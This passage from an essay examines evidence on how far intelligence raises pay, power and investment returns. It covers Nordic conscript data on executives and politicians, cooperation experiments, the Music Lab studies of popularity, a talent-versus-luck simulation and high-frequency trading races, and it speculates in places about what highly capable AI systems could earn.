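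The bell-curve model doesn't fit either country exactly. It predicts that average ability rises from about 0.5 SD at the 90th percentile of earnings to 1.07 SD in the top 1%, so it can explain the modest level of the Swedish plateau but not why it is flat. It also predicts the same spread of ability at every level of pay, with the middle half of men covering about 1.2 SD. In Finland, the middle half covers about 1.5 SD among lower earners and only 0.9 SD in the top 1%. This narrower spread may mean that good reasoning is closer to a requirement for the best-paid Finnish jobs than a single correlation suggests, although the test's maximum score could also make top earners look more alike than they are.

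The conscript studies leave out women. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) used a British study that tested children of both sexes at age 10 and asked 5,858 of them about their finances at 46. Ability and household income correlated at only 0.21, probably in part because household income includes a partner's earnings. With that correlation, the top 1% of households by income would average 0.56 SD above the mean in ability. Most financial outcomes rose or fell steadily as ability increased.

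### Chief executives

Pay is only one kind of success, and a rough guide to power. The head of a large company controls other people's work and money, so the selection of chief executives is better evidence of how people gain authority.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the Swedish military's records on 1.3 million men to a list of company heads that included about 26,000 of the men. Besides giving the written test, the military measured each man's height and had a psychologist interview him and score his persistence, emotional stability, sociability and willingness to take responsibility.

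The median head of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on the written test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The interview got 58% of the weight, the written test 31% and height 12%. The median large-company head was in the top 5% on this combined measure and in the top 0.1% in pay.

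These weights are some evidence against Patel's guess that extreme power has less to do with intelligence than with height. Written-test scores were a stronger predictor than height of who would run a Swedish company. Presidents and dictators might be different, but there are too few of them for a study like this.

Over 60,000 men in the records had a better combination of traits than the median large-company head. Some became doctors or academics and may never have wanted to run a company. But Adams and colleagues counted more than 100 men with such traits in lower management for every large-company head. They doubt that most of these managers lacked interest in the top job, and suggest that relevant experience, early connections or a lucky internship might decide who gets the position.

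Any imperfect correlation between ability and pay would produce part of the gap between the top 5% in traits and the top 0.1% in pay, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that something other than ability must explain high pay. On a bell curve, a man in the top 0.1% in pay is at least 3.09 SD above average. If ability and pay had a correlation of 0.3, a man at that threshold would typically be 0.93 SD above average in ability. The median large-company head is about 0.95 SD above average.

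The comparison of pay is stronger evidence. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the elite occupations in the study. After Adams and colleagues allowed for the three traits, the chief executives still earned 9.7 times as much, so the traits account for only about a tenth of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Among the chief executives, the traits explained about 9% of the variation in pay, while company size explained 39%.

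Company size matters partly because it multiplies the value a leader adds. Suppose better decisions raise a company's value by half a percent. That is $500,000 at a company worth $100 million and $50 million at one worth $10 billion. Large companies therefore have a reason to compete for slightly better leaders, and the larger companies in the study did have leaders with higher scores. But even a brilliant person can't produce the $50 million gain without holding such a post.

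Adams and colleagues also looked for signs that very high intelligence is a handicap for a chief executive, and found none. Pay rose nearly linearly with intelligence, even among the highest scorers.

American chief executives may rank higher in intelligence than Swedish ones. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Jonathan Wai that 38.6% of the heads of the 500 largest US companies attended a college or graduate school whose students probably score in the top 1%. Fewer than a fifth of the Swedish large-company heads were in the top 5%. But Wai had no test scores for the executives, so he treated attendance at a school with very high average scores as a sign of very high ability. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* (Wai, Brown and Chabris, 2018) uses the same method for billionaires and senators. Some students get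 into high-scoring schools with lower scores, perhaps through family connections, and they may be the ones most likely to end up running companies. The method could therefore overstate how able these people are.

### Mayors, members of parliament and doctors

Politicians depend on other people's consent more directly than company heads do. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish politicians with members of other professions. For each group, the table gives men's average score on the nine-point scale and average pay in 2011.

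| Group | Written test | Leadership interview | Yearly pay (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286,000 |
| Local councilors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802,000 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568,000 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530,000 |
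| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640,000 |

Among politicians, test scores rise with each step up in office. Between professions, however, the higher-scoring group sometimes earns less. Doctors scored about 0.6 SD higher than mayors on the written test but earned slightly less. Company heads earned three times as much as doctors despite scoring lower.

Barak and Edelman took this ordering as a sign that intelligence helps less in leadership than in technical work. That may be true, but the averages mostly reflect how people enter each profession. Medical schools admit students largely on their grades, while a future mayor has to rise through a local party. Few doctors ran for mayor and lost, so the table doesn't show how well a man with a doctor's test score would do in politics. Scores rise from candidate to member of parliament, which is better evidence on that question and suggests that ability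 helps.

Family background could also explain this pattern, since children of rich parents tend to score higher and know more influential people. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by comparing politicians with their brothers. The comparison of test scores covers only men. Elected politicians' lead over their brothers on the written test was 70% as large as their lead over the population. Their fathers' incomes were also close to those of the whole population, whereas the fathers of doctors and large-company heads were much richer than average. So in Swedish politics, at least, a person's own abilities matter a good deal more than family background. Sweden may be unusual, because candidates there stand on party lists and need very little money of their own.

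Both studies found that the qualities measured in the psychologist's interview mattered a lot. Lindqvist and Vestman (2009), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, report that Swedish men who earned very little or were unemployed long-term lacked these qualities, but not the reasoning ability measured by the written test.

Economists' term for these qualities, "noncognitive", is misleading when the question is what a machine could do. Getting on with people is partly a skill, and a system that learned it would have one of the advantages that chief executives have. Persistence and calm may come easily to software. Height, though, probably helps a man by changing how other people respond to him, and he can't become taller by reasoning. People might also respond to an AI based on what it is, which could help or hurt it.

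### Income from investments

People can become mayors or chief executives only if others choose them. Investors depend on others much less, because buying shares requires only money and a willing seller. If dependence on others limits how much intelligence raises income, test scores should predict investment income better than they predict wages.

Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found this in Swedish records on men born in 1951–75. Each extra SD of ability went with about 22% more labor earnings, but with about 80% more income from interest, dividends and gains on property or shares. (These figures come from the study's coefficients of 0.2 and almost 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, and leave out men with no income of the kind in question.)

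The larger percentage increase needn't mean more money. If a man earns 400,000 kronor from work and 10,000 from investments, 22% more pay is worth 88,000 kronor and 80% more investment income only 8,000. For most people, the main financial benefit of ability comes through higher pay.

The link between ability and investment income does not seem to arise simply because abler men save or inherit more. It barely changed when Bastani and colleagues allowed for earlier savings, and inheritances made no difference among the men for whom they had data. Comparing brothers weakened the link, but ability was still more than twice as strongly linked to investment income as to labor earnings. Abler men also earned higher returns on their wealth. Qualities measured in the interview, which matter a great deal for becoming a chief executive, were much less important for most kinds of investment income.

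Mark Grinblatt, Matti Keloharju and Juhani Linnainmaa had already found a similar advantage in a 2012 study that linked Finnish men's military test scores to their share trades. Men with high scores picked stocks better, timed their trades better and got better prices. They were also less likely to make the common mistake of selling shares that had risen while keeping those that had fallen.

These results fit the idea that intelligence raises earnings more when success depends less on being chosen by other people. They don't prove it, because investing differs from office work in other ways, including how much it rewards arithmetic. The Finnish investors also gained partly by avoiding mistakes that others made, so their advantage would shrink if everyone stopped making them.

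### How much inventors keep

Inventing also seems to depend more on thinking than on being chosen by other people. Terviö cites a Finnish study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that linked military test scores to patents. About 7% of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. This relationship is much steeper than the one between ability and pay.

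But inventors and their companies keep little of what their ideas are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001 as profits above a normal return on investment. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

Copying alone can produce a share this small. Suppose a new process saves $20 on each machine part, and the inventor keeps $15 of that in the first year. Imitators then cut the inventor's profit per part by a third each year. If one part is made each year, the inventor's total profit never exceeds $45, however long the process stays in use. Over 50 years the process saves $1,000, so the inventor keeps about 4.5% of the savings. Each imitator gives customers a better outside option when they bargain with the inventor.

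Richard Trevithick, Patel's example of an inventor who died in poverty, fared much worse. In 1804 one of his high-pressure engines hauled iron along a Welsh tramway, the first time a steam locomotive is known to have pulled a load on rails. He later spent about a decade in South America, working on engines for silver mines among other ventures, and came home in 1827 with almost nothing. Parliament turned down his petition for a reward.

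James Watt, who improved an earlier kind of steam engine, died rich. He had a capable business partner, Matthew Boulton, and Parliament had extended his patent to 1800. The contrast with Trevithick shows how an inventor's income can depend on partners and law as well as on the invention, though one can't conclude much from two men, especially since Trevithick was careless with money.

An AI company could earn a lot even if it kept only the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimates. If its systems produced innovations worth $10 trillion, its share would be $220 billion. It might keep more if rivals found its methods hard to copy, or less if their own AI systems could copy them in days. Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over all kinds of companies, most of which could not produce inventions in large numbers.

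High pay can also rise without any increase in ability. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, studied the surge in finance pay using Swedish test scores and American data. They found no evidence that finance workers had become more talented, on average or at the top, and concluded that these workers were capturing more *rents*, meaning pay above what it would take to keep them in the job. So a banker's pay might rise each year because of the industry they work in, while a more able engineer creates a great deal of value and keeps little of it.

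### Beyond the range of the records

The military's nine-point scale is a poor measure of exceptional intelligence because its top score covers everyone more than 1.75 SD above average. The cleverest person in most school classes would get the same score as the cleverest person in the country.

*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes an American study of gifted children, all roughly in the top 1% of ability, who took a mathematics test at about 13. The top group scored at the level of one person in 10,000, about 3.7 SD above average. As adults, they were considerably more likely than the lowest-scoring quarter to have earned a doctorate, a patent or a permanent post at a research university. So extra ability keeps helping in science well past the point where Swedish wages level off. But these are mostly rewards for solving problems, and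 the study doesn't show whether the top group were also better at winning elections or running companies.

Income is a poor measure of what ability could earn, because people don't choose careers only for the pay. The academic economists in the Swedish table had 20 years of schooling and earned less than mayors, presumably because many of them liked research. If the ablest people often prefer interesting work to well-paid work, the records understate how much their ability could have earned. An AI system directed to make money would not have that preference unless its training gave it one.

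Other features of the records might lead us to overstate what a machine could do. Everyone in them could own property, sign contracts and stand for office. High scorers also had an advantage because most people around them lacked comparable ability. If many companies use equally capable AI systems, none of them gains that advantage over the others.

Even without these complications, forecasts for a mind 20 SD above average vary enormously. If the Swedish trend in labor earnings continued that far, such a mind would earn about 55 times as much as an average man. If the trend in investment income continued, it would have about 160,000 times as much investment income as an average man. But if extra ability stopped raising labor earnings above 3 SD, it would earn only 1.8 times as much. The records fit all three forecasts almost equally well, because they include hardly anyone who scored above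 3 SD.

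## Experiments with people on cooperation and on how popularity builds

Test records compare a man with other men in his country, so they don't show what he gains from living among able people, which might matter more. The economist Garett Jones, in *Hive Mind*, calls this the paradox of IQ. According to Quartz, he and his colleague W. Joel Schneider found that one extra IQ point predicts about 1% more income for a person within a country, while one extra point in a country's average predicts about 6% more income per person. A difference of 15 points, or one SD, therefore predicts about 16% more income for a person and about 2.4 times the income per person for a country.

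Jones's explanation is that people who score well on tests tend to be more patient and cooperative, which also benefits the people around them. For example, a shopkeeper whose suppliers keep their promises spends less on lawyers, whether or not the shopkeeper is clever.

The national data are poor, though. Many comparisons rely on national IQ figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had test results for 81 countries and guessed the figures for another 104 from those of neighboring or similar countries. Many of the test results came from small, unrepresentative groups. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and put the average for sub-Saharan Africa at around 80, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Scores on international school tests come from better samples and also correlate with economic growth, but fewer poor countries take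 part.

Better data still wouldn't show whether higher test scores make countries richer or wealth raises test scores. Richer countries can afford better schools, food and medicine, all of which raise test scores. In many countries, average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the 20th century as people became richer and spent longer in school.

Something else might raise both scores and incomes. Suppose good government doubles a country's income directly and also raises average scores by 14 points by improving schools and children's health. If each point raises a person's own income by 1%, the well-governed country ends up 2.3 times as rich as a badly governed one. That works out at 6% per point, the figure Jones wants to explain, even though no one has become more cooperative.

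So the national figures fit Jones's explanation but can't confirm it. Experiments can at least test whether groups of high scorers cooperate more.

### A game in which cheating pays only once

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperate-or-cheat game in Wei Dai's "Smart Losers" argument. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs, in points that they later exchanged for money:

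| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 each | 12 for you, 50 for your partner |
| **You cheat** | 50 for you, 12 for your partner | 25 each |

In a single round, cheating earns a player more whatever the partner does. But in the main version of the experiment, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

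Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat and then cheats for the rest of the game. The game lasts four rounds on average, so you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points if you always cooperate. If you always cheat, you can expect 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of the other three, for a total of 125. By cheating, you gain 2 points in the first round but lose 69 over the later rounds.

If your partner always cheats, however, opening with cooperation and then protecting yourself earns you 13 points fewer than protecting yourself from the start, because you get 12 instead of 25 in the first round. Given both possibilities, cooperation is the better choice if you think there is more than about a 16% chance that your partner is the cooperative kind.

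### Sorting players by test score

Proto and colleagues recruited students at the University of Warwick, almost none of whom had studied game theory. On the first day the students took Raven's test, which asks people to find the missing piece of a pattern. Two days later, higher scorers and lower scorers came back for separate sessions and played games for 45 minutes, each game with a new anonymous partner. The researchers didn't explain how they had chosen the groups. Of the roughly 100 students they asked about this afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

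The groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

The groups diverged because low scorers were more likely to cheat right after a round in which both players had cooperated, although none of the strategies that Proto and colleagues identified made this worthwhile. The low scorers didn't begin with worse intentions, and both groups gave similar answers when asked why they cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare the cheating to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

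Even when lapses are rare, the chance of at least one grows with each round. If each player has a 2% chance of a lapse in any round, a pair gets through three more rounds without one 89% of the time, compared with 61% if the chance is 8%. A cheated partner usually retaliates and may then be warier of the next partner.

The high scorers weren't simply nicer people. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one unusual high-scoring session. In games that short, cooperating is the better choice only if at least 38% of partners are cooperative. The two groups also earned about the same in two other games, where players gain nothing by breaking an agreement, even in the short run.

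Personality mattered less than reasoning. Groups of agreeable people were about 10 percentage points more cooperative at first, but other groups soon caught up. Groups of conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because their cautious members didn't want to risk being cheated.

### Who gained from mixing the groups

In other sessions, high and low scorers played together. Cooperation rose over time among both. The high scorers cooperated more and earned more, but by the end the low scorers had nearly caught up in earnings.

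Proto and colleagues compared the sessions to estimate how a player's group affected their earnings. Someone with a given test score earned about 3 points less per round in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one. For comparison, a pair who always cooperate earn 23 points a round more than a pair who always cheat. High scorers did about as well in mixed groups as among themselves, so mixing helped the low scorers without clearly hurting anyone else.

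One reason may be that high scorers were at least as strict with cheats as low scorers were. Proto and colleagues think this taught the high scorers' partners that cheating wasn't worthwhile.

A player's partners could matter more than the player's own skill. The researchers estimated how often players used each of six standard strategies near the end of the separate sessions, and what each strategy would earn. In the low-scoring groups, the best of the six would have earned about 36 points a round, while players in the high-scoring groups averaged about 46. A player using the best of these strategies among low scorers would therefore have done worse than an average player among high scorers. An exceptionally clever player might have found a better strategy, but partners changed every few rounds, which left little time to influence how any of them played.

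In *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) tested directly whether cooperation depends on the intelligence of the pair as well as the individual. (This is the same Jones cited earlier.) Students at George Mason University played ten rounds with one partner and took Raven's test afterwards. A player's own score didn't predict how often that player cooperated, but the pair's average score predicted how often both cooperated in the same round. Both players cooperated in 22% of rounds overall, and the estimates imply about 32% for two players who each score 1 SD above average.

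This can happen because mutual cooperation requires both players to keep cooperating in each round. Among players whose first round had gone well, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again, though there were only 51 such players. With just 83 pairs in total, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of a player's own score, and the evidence that high-scoring pairs earned more was weak.

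The Warwick players' own scores were correlated with how much they cooperated, which seems to conflict with the George Mason result. The George Mason students may not have played long enough for a difference to appear. They played only ten rounds, and the Warwick groups behaved alike for about their first 20.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also describe two older experiments. In one, twins played 100 rounds against each other, and the correlation between a pair's average IQ and their joint cooperation was 0.31. In the other, which ran for 150 rounds, the correlation was 0.1 and could have been due to chance.

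These players mostly did not know each other's scores, and knowing them can do harm. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned how intelligent their partners were. High scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less, whereas Wei Dai argues that ordinary players stop trusting the smart ones. In another game, where players had to agree on who would get the better share, high scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination fell.

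The experiments support part of Jones's explanation. Some of the benefit of intelligence goes to a person's partners, and how much an intelligent person gains depends on who those partners are. But the experiments can't show that this accounts for the sixfold difference between the national and personal figures, because a country's income depends on much more than whether pairs of strangers cooperate.

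### How much further a smarter player could go

In the Warwick game, two players can average at most 48 points a round, and the high-scoring groups were already earning about 46. A group of superintelligent players could therefore have scored only about 4% more than a group of bright students. A very simple program that copies its partner's last move could do the same, because it applies the rule every time.

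Players also gain little by exploiting each other, since cheating a trusting partner earns only 2 points more than cooperating. We therefore shouldn't be too reassured that the high scorers in mixed sessions didn't make large gains at their partners' expense. A much smarter player might behave differently if a single betrayal brought in millions.

The stakes in the real experiments were small, with the Warwick students taking home about £20 each. They couldn't talk, sign a contract, choose their partners or walk away. Most business relationships also last longer than four rounds. Some of these restrictions probably reduced the value of intelligence, because a good judge of character gains a lot from choosing partners. The players were all university students, so even the "low" groups probably weren't low in intelligence compared with the whole population.

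The results suggest that many AI systems that cooperated reliably with each other could gain more than a single such system could among unreliable partners. Whether AI systems do cooperate reliably is a separate question, and reasoning well about a game isn't enough if they have reasons to cheat.

### Why a small lead can be worth a fortune

A good partner makes you better off in the prisoner's dilemma, but in many markets the people most like you are your rivals, and your income depends on whether customers choose you over them. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how slight differences in talent could produce enormous differences in pay in such markets.

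Suppose listeners would pay $10.50 to hear one singer and $10 to hear another. If each can sing only in a hall with 10,000 seats, and there are enough listeners to fill both halls, the better singer earns $105,000 and the other earns $100,000, so a 5% difference in quality brings a 5% difference in pay.

Now suppose the two singers sell recordings, which cost almost nothing to copy, to 10 million people who will each buy one. Even if the weaker singer cuts the price nearly to zero, the better one can charge just under 50 cents more and still sell to everybody. The better singer earns about $5 million and the other almost nothing.

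This result occurs when one performer can serve the whole market cheaply and customers prefer one good performance to several mediocre ones. Software meets both conditions at least as well as music does, so a slightly better AI system could take most of a market. The next-best product would still limit the owner's profit per customer.

A larger lead would let the better singer charge more. In some contests, though, a larger lead earns nothing extra. A candidate who wins an election by one vote gets the same office as one who wins by a million. This is a *rank-based reward*, a payoff that depends on being ahead of rivals, however small the lead. A slight advantage is then extremely valuable, and any further advantage is nearly worthless except as protection against bad luck.

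People who choose performers for a living often can't tell who is better, though in Rosen's account customers can. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, note that eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, and that major record companies lose money on an estimated 90% of the artists they sign. One company spent $2.2 million on a singer's first album and sold 378 copies in three months. If the most successful products were so much better than the rest, we would expect experts to recognize them beforehand.

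### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

One possible answer is cumulative advantage, which could arise here because people copy each other. In ordinary life we can't test this, because each song is released only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around the problem by building a website on which they could release the same songs many times. (Matthew Salganik later led the Fragile Families Challenge.)

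The site, called Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free. In all, 14,341 people took part in two experiments, most of them young Americans. Each experiment had nine separate groups:

- About 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs, so they chose independently.
- Eight other groups, or "worlds", had about 700 people each. They could also see how many earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

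Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. If a song's success depended only on how good it was, it should have done about equally well in all eight worlds. The independent group's choices measured "quality", meaning how much this audience liked a song when nobody influenced them.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world's most downloaded songs came first. Visitors then had almost a 50% chance of listening to the top song but only about a 5% chance of listening to a song in the middle of the list.

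Copying made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. In the second experiment, it was 0.19 among people choosing independently and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds where participants could see the download counts.

It also made success harder to predict. According to Peter Dodds, writing in Nautilus, one song came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that a song among the five best had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. (By pure chance it would be about 10%.)

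Some of this variation would have happened anyway, because each song got only about 20 downloads per world. But two random halves of the independent listeners agreed with each other more closely than the influenced worlds did.

Quality mattered a lot on average. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds in the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ranks in the second. So we could tell fairly well which songs tended to succeed, but not which would win in a particular world, and a record company has only one world in which to release each song.

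"Quality" also depended on the audience. When Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international, success was about as unequal as before, but different songs became popular. A ballad called "Life's Mystery", which had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The new listeners also tried about twice as many songs each, and success seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

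Someone who could fake popularity would have an advantage. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed visitors an inverted download ranking, so that the least popular songs seemed the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking gradually became true, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

People in real markets could copy each other more or less than they did in Music Lab. Advertising, reviews and conversations between friends probably encourage copying more than a download count does. But a teenager risks nothing by listening to an unfamiliar free song, while a hospital buying equipment has more reason to find out for itself which product works best.

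### Giving strangers a head start

Music Lab was an artificial market. In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors tried something similar on real websites, by giving randomly chosen people an early success they hadn't earned. As Quartz and SUNY describe, they used four sites:

- On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, they gave money to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding yet.
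- On Epinions, they gave good ratings to some reviews of products.
- On Wikipedia, they gave awards to some of the site's productive editors.
- On Change.org, they added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions.

The Kickstarter projects that got the money were about twice as likely as the others to attract more. Since the researchers had chosen them at random, better ideas couldn't explain the difference. Recipients on the other sites also tended to do better afterwards. But a second round of tests found that doubling the gift didn't double the further success.

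The petitions gave the weakest result. About 66% of those with added signatures got at least one more, compared with 52% of the rest, but they averaged only 2.32 new signatures against 1.74, a difference that could have been due to chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a larger test, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it.

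This time the effect was clearly real, at least after the researchers excluded people who had signed many of the petitions. But it was tiny, since it took about 150 early signatures to attract one more. At that rate, a lucky start would make almost no difference to whether a campaign succeeded.

The likely reason is that the petition test isolated one small part of the process. Visitors saw a larger number next to the petition, but the number wasn't large enough to move it onto the site's list of popular petitions, where more people would have seen it. In the second Music Lab experiment, the page listed songs in order of popularity, and popularity had a much larger effect. Early luck seems to matter much more when popularity also brings attention.

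A capable agent can use this by finding out how a site ranks its products and trying to get noticed early. It can also try many times. If a top-quality song has a 50% chance of reaching the top five, someone who releases ten such songs, each in a separate market, has a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

### A simulation of talent and luck

The best-known argument that luck matters more than talent comes from a computer simulation. In *Talent versus Luck* (2018), Alessandro Pluchino, Alessio Biondo and Andrea Rapisarda simulated 1,000 people over 40-year careers. Talent ranged from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and everyone started with 10 units of money.

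Lucky and unlucky events then happened to people at random. A lucky event doubled a person's money with a probability equal to their talent, so someone with a talent of 0.6 had a 60% chance of doubling their money. An unlucky event halved a person's money, however talented they were.

In one run, the richest person finished with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than 1 unit. The simulation shows that when gains multiply, huge differences in wealth can arise among people who differ only slightly in talent. The conclusion that the rich are mostly lucky, which news reports often drew from it, comes almost entirely from the simulation's rules.

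If two people each meet five lucky events, the one with average talent uses three of them on average. Someone 1 SD more talented uses three and a half, and typically ends up with about 40% more money. A single extra unlucky event wipes out that lead. Talent doesn't prevent unlucky events or help anyone find more opportunities, pick better ones or learn from mistakes.

Even a superintelligence could do little under these rules. Its talent couldn't be higher than 1, so it would use all five chances, while an average person would use three, and it would typically end up four times as rich.

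Pluchino and his co-authors assumed, without measuring it, that able people don't find more opportunities than others, and changing that rule gives a very different answer. Suppose the most talented person, at 0.89, were also good at finding opportunities and met ten lucky events instead of five. That person would use about nine of them and typically end up about 60 times as rich as someone of average talent who met five.

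## Fast traders in financial markets

A machine can get more opportunities than a person by reaching them first. Stock exchanges are the best place to measure the value of this speed, because computers trade there thousands of times faster than a person can react, and the exchanges record every order.

### How a trader profits from being first

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each company's shares, which is a list of standing offers to buy or sell them. Suppose the best offer to sell is 500 shares at £10.01 and the best offer to buy is 500 shares at £9.99. Anyone can accept either offer immediately. The 2p difference is the *spread*, which is the reward that firms posting offers get for being ready to deal.

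Now news arrives that makes the shares worth £10.04. The offer to sell at £10.01 is out of date, or *stale*. The firm that posted it sends a message to withdraw it, while other firms send messages to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, even by a millionth of a second, the buyer gets shares worth £5,020 for £5,005, and the firm that posted the offer loses £15.

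In the no-trade theorem, the problem is that one party knows more than the other, but here everyone may see the news at the same moment. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the design of the exchange is at fault. Even if all the firms have the same information and equally good equipment, the exchange has to process one message first, and its sender profits. If news makes one firm's offer out of date and five equally fast firms race to accept it, the first firm withdraws it in time only once in six tries on average.

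Firms that post offers cover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread, so ordinary investors pay for the races even though they don't take part in them. Suppose that for every 20 ordinary investors who trade with a firm, the price twice jumps by 5p and a fast or well-informed trader takes the firm's stale offer. If the firm earns *h* pence a share from each ordinary investor, it loses 5 − *h* on each jump. It breaks even when 20 × *h* = 2 × (5 − *h*), which makes *h* about 0.45p. If one of the two jumps is caused by public news and the firm no longer loses the race to react to it, *h* falls to about 0.24p.

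### Shorter opportunities, same profit

Budish and colleagues studied two securities that track the same index of 500 large US companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices normally move together, but not over intervals as short as a thousandth of a second. When the futures price rises, a fast trader can sell the futures contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

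According to the Richmond Fed, the typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but remained just as profitable. The profit depends on how far one price jumps before the other moves, which faster equipment doesn't change. Traders therefore had to become about 14 times as fast to keep making the same amount.

### Races on the London exchange

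Ordinary market data include trades but not failed attempts to trade, so they can't be used to identify races between traders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same offer almost simultaneously and at least one succeeded and one failed.

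Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). For a typical large company, the races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Aquilina and colleagues would have expected messages to arrive this close together fewer than four times a day if their timing had been random.

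Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for about 85% of the first losers. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of the trades that won a race were losing money a second later. In the UK, the races were worth roughly £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the annual total for the world's stock markets at about $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This estimate is rough because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange.

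The races cost other investors 0.53 *basis points* (hundredths of a percent) of the value they trade outside the races. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays just over £3 for the spread, and about 53p of that is due to the races. If they do this once a year for 30 years, the races cost them about £16 in total. A pension fund that trades £10 billion a year loses about £530,000 a year.

### What a bigger lead would be worth

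A trader who wins a race by five microseconds gets the same shares at the same price as one who wins by five seconds. The reward for each race depends on rank, though a trader with a bigger lead in speed can still win more of the many races each day. The most successful firm in London won 21% of the races. If it had become fast enough to win them all, its income from racing could have grown about fivefold, and any further speed would have earned it nothing. The actual gain would probably have been smaller, because firms that knew they would always lose would have posted fewer offers or widened their spreads.

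A lead is also expensive to keep. Firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and rooftop space beside exchanges. Suppose six equal firms share $60 million a year and one of them buys a $4 million link that lets it win every race. It now makes $56 million and the others make nothing, so each of them buys a link too. Each firm then makes $6 million instead of $10 million, and the only other change is that prices adjust slightly sooner.

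The evidence that this spending uses up much of the profit is weaker than the evidence on rank. Aquilina and colleagues measured the value of the races before subtracting the cost of equipment and staff, so the firms keep less than $5 billion, but nobody can tell from these data how much less.

Even before those costs, the winners' profits came to only 0.42 basis points of the total value traded, or £42 in every million. The average stale offer is mispriced by about half the smallest possible price change and covers a limited number of shares. Being faster increases neither the mispricing nor the number of shares. Still, the profits are a lot of money for the few firms that collect most of them.

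### Rules that take the advantage away

Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them at the single price where supply meets demand, instead of handling each order as it arrives. A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if news came in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, about one time in 10,000. If the news came earlier, the firm with the stale offer would have time to withdraw it.

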